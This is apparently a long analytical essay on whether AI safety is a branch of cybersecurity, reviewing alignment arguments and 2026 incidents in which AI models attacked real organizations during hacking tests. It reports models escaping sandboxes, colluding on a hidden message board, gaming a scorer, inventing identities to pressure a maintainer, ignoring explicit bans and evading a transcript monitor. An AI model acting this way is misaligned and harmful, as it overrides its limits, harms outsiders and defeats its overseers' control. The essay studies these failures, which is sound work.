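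2. Make sure that it is not faking good behaviour to mislead them.
3. Learn how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions in dangerous ones too.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power and similar behaviour.

Only the step about faking necessarily involves an adversary. The AI that avoids mechanical locks fails at the third step even though it is hiding nothing, and Carlsmith said this was the step where he felt "most at sea". But he guessed that faking would be the hardest problem. If he is right, the part of alignment that most resembles security may also be the most difficult, which would support the method claim.

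Carlsmith expected writing the instructions to be the easiest step, since "do not take over the world" is not a subtle rule. This weakens the objection that security cannot supply a policy. Where the danger is a violent takeover, nearly everyone agrees on the policy, and the difficulty is getting the AI to follow it. But Carlsmith deliberately discussed only that danger, and choosing *w* for the clinic is harder, even though far less is at stake.

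Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI doesn't need human values to be safe in his sense, because an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions in the situations that matter. Getting an AI to do that is a narrower task than giving it a complete and correct set of values, which Yampolskiy considered impossible.

Restrictions also make it safer to work on an AI's aims. Carlsmith advises developers to increase an AI's abilities only while it cannot do catastrophic damage, study it thoroughly, and then consider giving it more freedom. Good confinement lets developers continue such studies for longer, but it does not show them how to change the criteria by which the AI chooses. Carlsmith does not claim to have solved that problem either, and he doubts that his approach deserves to be called a plan.

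### Which risks fit a threat model

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with eight categories in all. If the asset in a threat model can be anything of value, not only a computer system, the categories sort as follows:

| Risk | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Full | Criminals and state-backed groups use AI against computer systems |
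| Biological and chemical weapons | Full | Somebody wants a weapon, and testers can ask how much a model would help |
| Criminal use of AI-generated content | Full | Fraudsters, blackmailers and makers of non-consensual intimate images have definite victims |
| Influence and manipulation | Partial | A propagandist is an attacker, but a model can mislead people without one |
| Loss of control | Partial | Defenders can treat the AI as the attacker, but its behaviour may also fail to carry over to new situations |
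| Reliability | None | Invented facts, faulty code and bad advice need no attacker |
| Effects on the labour market | None | Employers replace workers lawfully and for ordinary commercial reasons |
| Risks to human autonomy | None | People choose to rely on AI and may lose skills or human contact as a result |

Some of these placements are debatable. An attacker can make a model unreliable on purpose, and a company might design a companion chatbot to make lonely people dependent on it. Defenders should include such cases in their threat models. But they would remain a small part of those categories, because most wrong answers and most reliance on AI are not deliberately caused.

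A risk can fit fully without being a cybersecurity risk, as the example of the terrorist with a chatbot showed. Cyberattacks are the only whole category that clearly belongs to cybersecurity, though some of the fraud does too.

The count of three, two and three doesn't measure how serious each risk is, and it depends on the edition. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Privacy often involves an attacker, but bias and environmental damage usually don't, so the 2025 list gives less support to the claim that AI safety is a subset of cybersecurity. AISI provided the report's secretariat, but an independent team of writers decided its contents. A separate United Nations assessment covers the broader subjects. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases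 preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes its preliminary version, which includes human rights, the environment and child safety.

### Can the subset claim be rescued?

Someone defending the claim could treat the AI itself as the adversary, because a strong optimizer finds the same flaws as an attacker. Carlsmith gives this idea considerable support by observing that a virus does not infiltrate the laboratories developing a vaccine against it, and that a nuclear plant is not trying to be unsafe. A power-seeking AI, by contrast, could study its opponents' plans and work against them. Developers' evidence about such an AI would be unreliable in the way that a spy's account of himself is, and security specialists have long experience with that kind of problem.

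This reply also works fairly well for reward hacking. An engineer who expected the worst of Vaid's agents would not have accepted code on the basis of tests the agents could read. But the threat model would have to describe an odd insider, one who is usually honest alone and usually dishonest after seeing a colleague get away with something. The reply also doesn't cover the clinic, whose scheduling system follows its instructions perfectly, or the country that runs out of editors. It supports much of the method claim for powerful agents, but it supports the subset claim only for failures in which an AI acts against the people in charge of it.

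Someone defending the claim that AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity could instead count the integrity of the AI's objective as an asset, as Yampolskiy did with reward functions in 2014. A company can check a model's integrity by comparing hashes of its files from before and after delivery, which would reveal whether an attacker had altered them in between. But the clinic's objective was wrong when the clinic wrote it, and the agent that deletes smaller databases was wrong when its training ended. A hash check would not detect either fault, because neither system ever had a correct version to compare against.

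One could define integrity more broadly, so that an objective has it only if it represents what people really need. Every alignment failure would then violate integrity, and the subset claim would be true by definition. But the broader definition would not make security specialists any better at choosing *w*, or at finding out which of two rules an agent had learned, so people would still have to look outside security for the methods. Vaid uses the word in something like this broader sense, writing that the integrity of agents' shared work "becomes a problem of social influence", and draws on psychologists' research into conformity to explain it.

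Writing from outside AI, William Young and Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013) that safety and security specialists share the task of preventing losses. In their method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), experts in security, operations and the system's subject matter work from the top down to identify the vulnerable states that lead to losses, then constrain the system to keep it out of those states. They focus more on the structure that left the system vulnerable than on the threat that triggers a loss.

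The company that lost its customer database was in a vulnerable state because an agent could delete live records without anyone else's approval. Requiring two people to approve any bulk deletion would remove that state, whatever the reason for the deletion.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, wanted security specialists to look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out. The method also applies beyond software. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on the same approach, lists operations, management and social culture among the means of enforcing constraints. Analysts could therefore, in principle, use it to study how publishers train future editors, though no single engineer or manager controls a whole labour market.

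This is the best of the replies, but it supports a different claim, that attacks and accidents should be treated together, with one method and perhaps one team. On this view, safety and security are both parts of systems engineering, and neither is a branch of the other. *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (Young and Leveson, 2014) also proposes applying a safety method to security risks, whereas the method claim is that safety should borrow from security.

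Two of the original questions remain. Engineers can enforce a ban on deleting live records by withholding a permission, but they cannot enforce a constraint such as "do not deceive the people who test you" that way, so they would still need the research Carlsmith describes. Analysts must also know which losses matter before they can begin. At the clinic, they could establish that the schedule must never leave a seriously ill patient until last, but somebody would still have to decide who went first if two arrived together.

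## AI models break into real systems during tests, 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI models had entered the systems of real organizations during security tests. Nobody had told the models to attack those organizations. The incidents help test the claim that AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity, because they involved both weak security and models that kept attacking when they had reason to stop.

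### The incidents

The tests measure how well a model can hack. Testers usually set an exercise called capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find a piece of secret information. They switch off the filters that block hacking in released products to find out the most the model can do. They normally run the exercise in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems, to protect everybody else.

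On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents meant to work separately had found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

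Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. In September it added a fourth incident, from January. In all four cases, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's similarly named fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk, and deleted records.

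AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July and made it public on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could take these actions without escaping from the test environment.

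A test environment also gave a Meta model access to real systems by mistake, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's later study of its own incident, cites a September NBC News report that a Google model had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems.

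### The case against the test environments

Many security specialists blamed the people who built the tests. In the Axios article *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (4 August), Aviv Nahum of Above Security called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio said that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, the vulnerability is the environment, not the model.

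The organizations' own accounts support much of this. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May, and the company accepts that it should have responded sooner to early signals. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended.

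AISI allowed open internet access after judging the risk acceptable for earlier models, and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began. In some runs, mistaken instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

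However, better security would not always have been simple. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan mostly side with the security specialists. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that nobody has yet solved how to control more capable agents.

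Isolation can also make a test less informative. Dan Lahav runs Irregular, a testing company whose configuration mistakes had let models reach the internet. He told reporters that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat, according to Insurance Journal. A human attacker has internet access, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is.

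### The case against the models

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Its models had often written that the internet they could see was a simulation, and the company accepted that they believed this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after finding that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, which it called biased reasoning. It also found that the models were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

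In one experiment, Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognize a real system, which suggests that having a task to finish distorted the original's reading of the evidence. Some of the difference may have come from the original instructions, which wrongly described Mythos 5 as offline.

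Schneier put more of the blame on the instructions. After reading those that AISI published, he concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes, like a genie that grants a wish in an unwelcome way. AISI confirmed that it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier argued that goals stated in human language are always underspecified, so such behaviour will always be possible.

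Järviniemi and colleagues tested what would have made Mythos 5 stop. During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued in a simulation with no internet access.

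After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 trials.

Information about who would be hurt therefore changed the model's answers but not its actions, while an explicit ban usually changed its actions. This partly supports Schneier, because the ban closed most of the loophole. But a loophole cannot explain the three trials in which Mythos 5 ignored the ban. With so few trials, the true rate of ignoring the ban could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. People would also expect a human security tester to know, without a written rule, that strangers are not legitimate targets.

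OpenAI's agents give stronger evidence against the idea that the models merely misunderstood. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time still joined quickly. Their aim was to learn how to fool the exercise's automatic scorer, and they tended to help their peers, much as Vaid's agents copied cheats they had seen succeed. One agent hesitated because the attack might be unauthorized, then continued after another agent posted "GO". The post worked like a planted instruction, except that it came from another agent in the same test.

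Most of the agents on the board had impossible or apparently impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercise's 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems discussed on the board. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

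Training affects how models behave even when the environment stays the same. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested models in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident. None of the production models it tested attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs.

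Anthropic also identified a probable contributing cause, its decision to leave some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training. The tasks in these exercises were impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and because employees found the version without them more usable. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took an intermediate version of Mythos 5 and resumed training using a wider range of these exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

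These results come from simulations, and investigators rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Newer models are also better at recognizing alignment tests. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in AISI's version of the incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from the model suspecting a test. The trend also differs between developers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks in that model than in earlier OpenAI models, although GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fabricated.

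### Would one safeguard have been enough?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published enough detail for a rough judgment about each incident:

| Incident | Would a sound environment alone have prevented it? | Would a well-aligned model alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes, but it had to withstand flaws that nobody knew about | Yes, if almost every agent had refused |
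| Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | Yes, by staying offline as planned | Yes, because it had ample evidence that the internet was real |
| Opus 4.7 attacks the wrong company | Yes, by staying offline as planned | Probably, if the model had checked that it had permission |
| An internal Anthropic model breaks into outside accounts | Yes, by staying offline as planned | Probably, if it had read the evidence fairly from the start |
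| An early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Yes, by staying offline as planned | Unclear, because it attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Mythos 5 targets a software maintainer in AISI's test | Yes, with limits on what agents could do online | Yes, by leaving real people alone |

The Opus 4.7 case shows that an aligned model can still do damage if its testers misinform it. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model attacked much less often. A working barrier would prevent this kind of damage too.

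Training agents to refuse also protects less well when there are many of them. If each of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had been 99% likely to refuse, about 12 would still have joined the attack on average. Alderson expects a security control to fix a problem completely, and this result would fall far short. Twelve agents might have achieved much less than the 700 that joined, because the agents depended on one another's work, but single agents made some of the most important discoveries.

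The middle column of the table offers only weak support for the subset claim. A sound environment would have prevented every incident, but this is nearly true by definition, since an environment that let agents attack outsiders would not count as sound. A problem also does not belong to a field just because that field can prevent it. For example, car engineers can prevent drunk driving with a lock that tests the driver's breath, but this does not make alcoholism a car engineering problem.

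The incidents were also unusually favourable to the claim that AI safety is a subset of cybersecurity, because the tests were about hacking and the likely harm was a break-in. All the incidents fit NIST's broad description of agent security, and they also fit Lin and colleagues' definition if an agent that knowingly attacks outsiders counts as an adversary. But the agent that gives a patient bad medical advice is still a counterexample to the claim.

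Isolation also works much better for tests than for ordinary work. A model can practise hacking on a machine with no outside connection, although the results may be less realistic. An agent that handles a company's email has to reach real people to be useful, so the company must rely partly on the agent's judgment.

Poor alignment can weaken a security control. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Other safeguards did better, and Anthropic says its new real-time monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

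Security measures can make a badly behaved model less dangerous. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, but also investigated alignment as a further cause. The incidents support the method claim, but they also show why developers need to change the models.

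### The dispute between the professions

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI safety researchers largely saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment, while cybersecurity practitioners largely saw them as a failure by companies to take basic precautions. In October, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) reported in TIME that the two communities were clashing over how to control AI and who decides whether it is safe.

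Schneier wanted governments to focus on defence instead of trying to control AI models. His essay called export controls, kill switches, restrictions on who may use a model and pauses in research "all futile". Most of these measures apply in only one country, and most cannot control a model that people run on their own computers. He estimated that American companies were at most a few months ahead, and cited Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, as a rival to their best products.

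Schneier also argued that restrictions on AI models had hurt the victim, Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models, because both companies limit what their models will do in cybersecurity, so it used a Chinese model instead. Schneier therefore wanted the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking abilities, so that defenders could use the best ones.

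Other security specialists share his aim but don't reject control altogether. Three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He wanted companies to make their models' hacking abilities widely available, but to monitor their use and respond quickly to abuse.

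People worried about losing control of AI drew nearly the opposite conclusion. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's capacity to control them reliably. Anthropic called for developers to slow down together, in a way others could verify, so that safety and security research had time to catch up. While OpenAI tested its safeguards, it kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results.

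Schneier's argument is strongest against policies that try to prevent other people from getting hacking abilities. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased and ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could have monitored it more closely or stopped it. A rule requiring developers to do this would be useful even if Chinese models were equally capable. It would not bind somebody elsewhere who ran an open model carelessly, so defenders would still need the tools Schneier wants them to have.

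AISI's results also suggest that relying on defence alone will become harder. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack in simulation, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle rather than the harm the attack would do. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that unsanctioned attacks could therefore become more common as models get better at overcoming obstacles. Strong defences would help against such models, but would have to improve as fast as the models did.

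In September, Senator Bernie Sanders invited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and METR's Ajeya Cotra to brief senators on the dangers of AI. Rob T. Lee, a cybersecurity specialist, objected in *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026) that none of the three had made a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. He wrote that when a model lies or breaks out of a sandbox, it is "an incident to investigate, not a personality quirk to study". Investigators need evidence, a timeline and a way to contain the damage, and his profession has long experience with all of these.

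Lee called AI safety and cybersecurity "different jobs" and did not claim that the first is part of the second. He compared AI safety to teaching a teenager the rules of the road, and cybersecurity to making sure that the brakes work. He wanted both professions involved. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026) comes closer to the method claim. It presents cybersecurity as a model for making AI safety enforceable by defining limits, testing them and proving compliance.

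AI safety researchers can reply that they already investigate incidents. Cotra spent part of the summer reconstructing the Hugging Face attack with Wijk and Greenblatt from more than a thousand transcripts. METR also wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the "motives" behind the models' actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

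They also have a good reason to study what Lee calls quirks. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that investigators cannot infer bad intent from a bad action alone. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers showed it fake defamatory material about Anthropic. The model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection attack, which it was trained to ignore, but its response looked like deception. Anthropic made the opposite mistake in July, when it reconstructed what its models had done but accepted their explanations too readily. It corrected itself only after rerunning the models with altered evidence, an experiment that investigators cannot run on a human suspect.

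But Lee was right that safety researchers cannot do the whole job. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response to the incident or its planned repairs, and OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. Some useful methods come from outside both safety and security. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* borrows from verification and validation, the engineering practice of checking systems against their requirements. It proposes sorting situations into categories, finding those in which a model behaves worst, retraining the model and testing it on new cases. The paper acknowledges that this would not catch a model that was deliberately trying to defeat the tests.

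OpenAI's experience in early July shows why the two groups need each other's information. The company opened a security incident on 5 July after agents overloaded a shared software service. Its security team closed a known weakness and later rebuilt the service. The leaders handling the response did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. The rebuild happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had created a new one, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.
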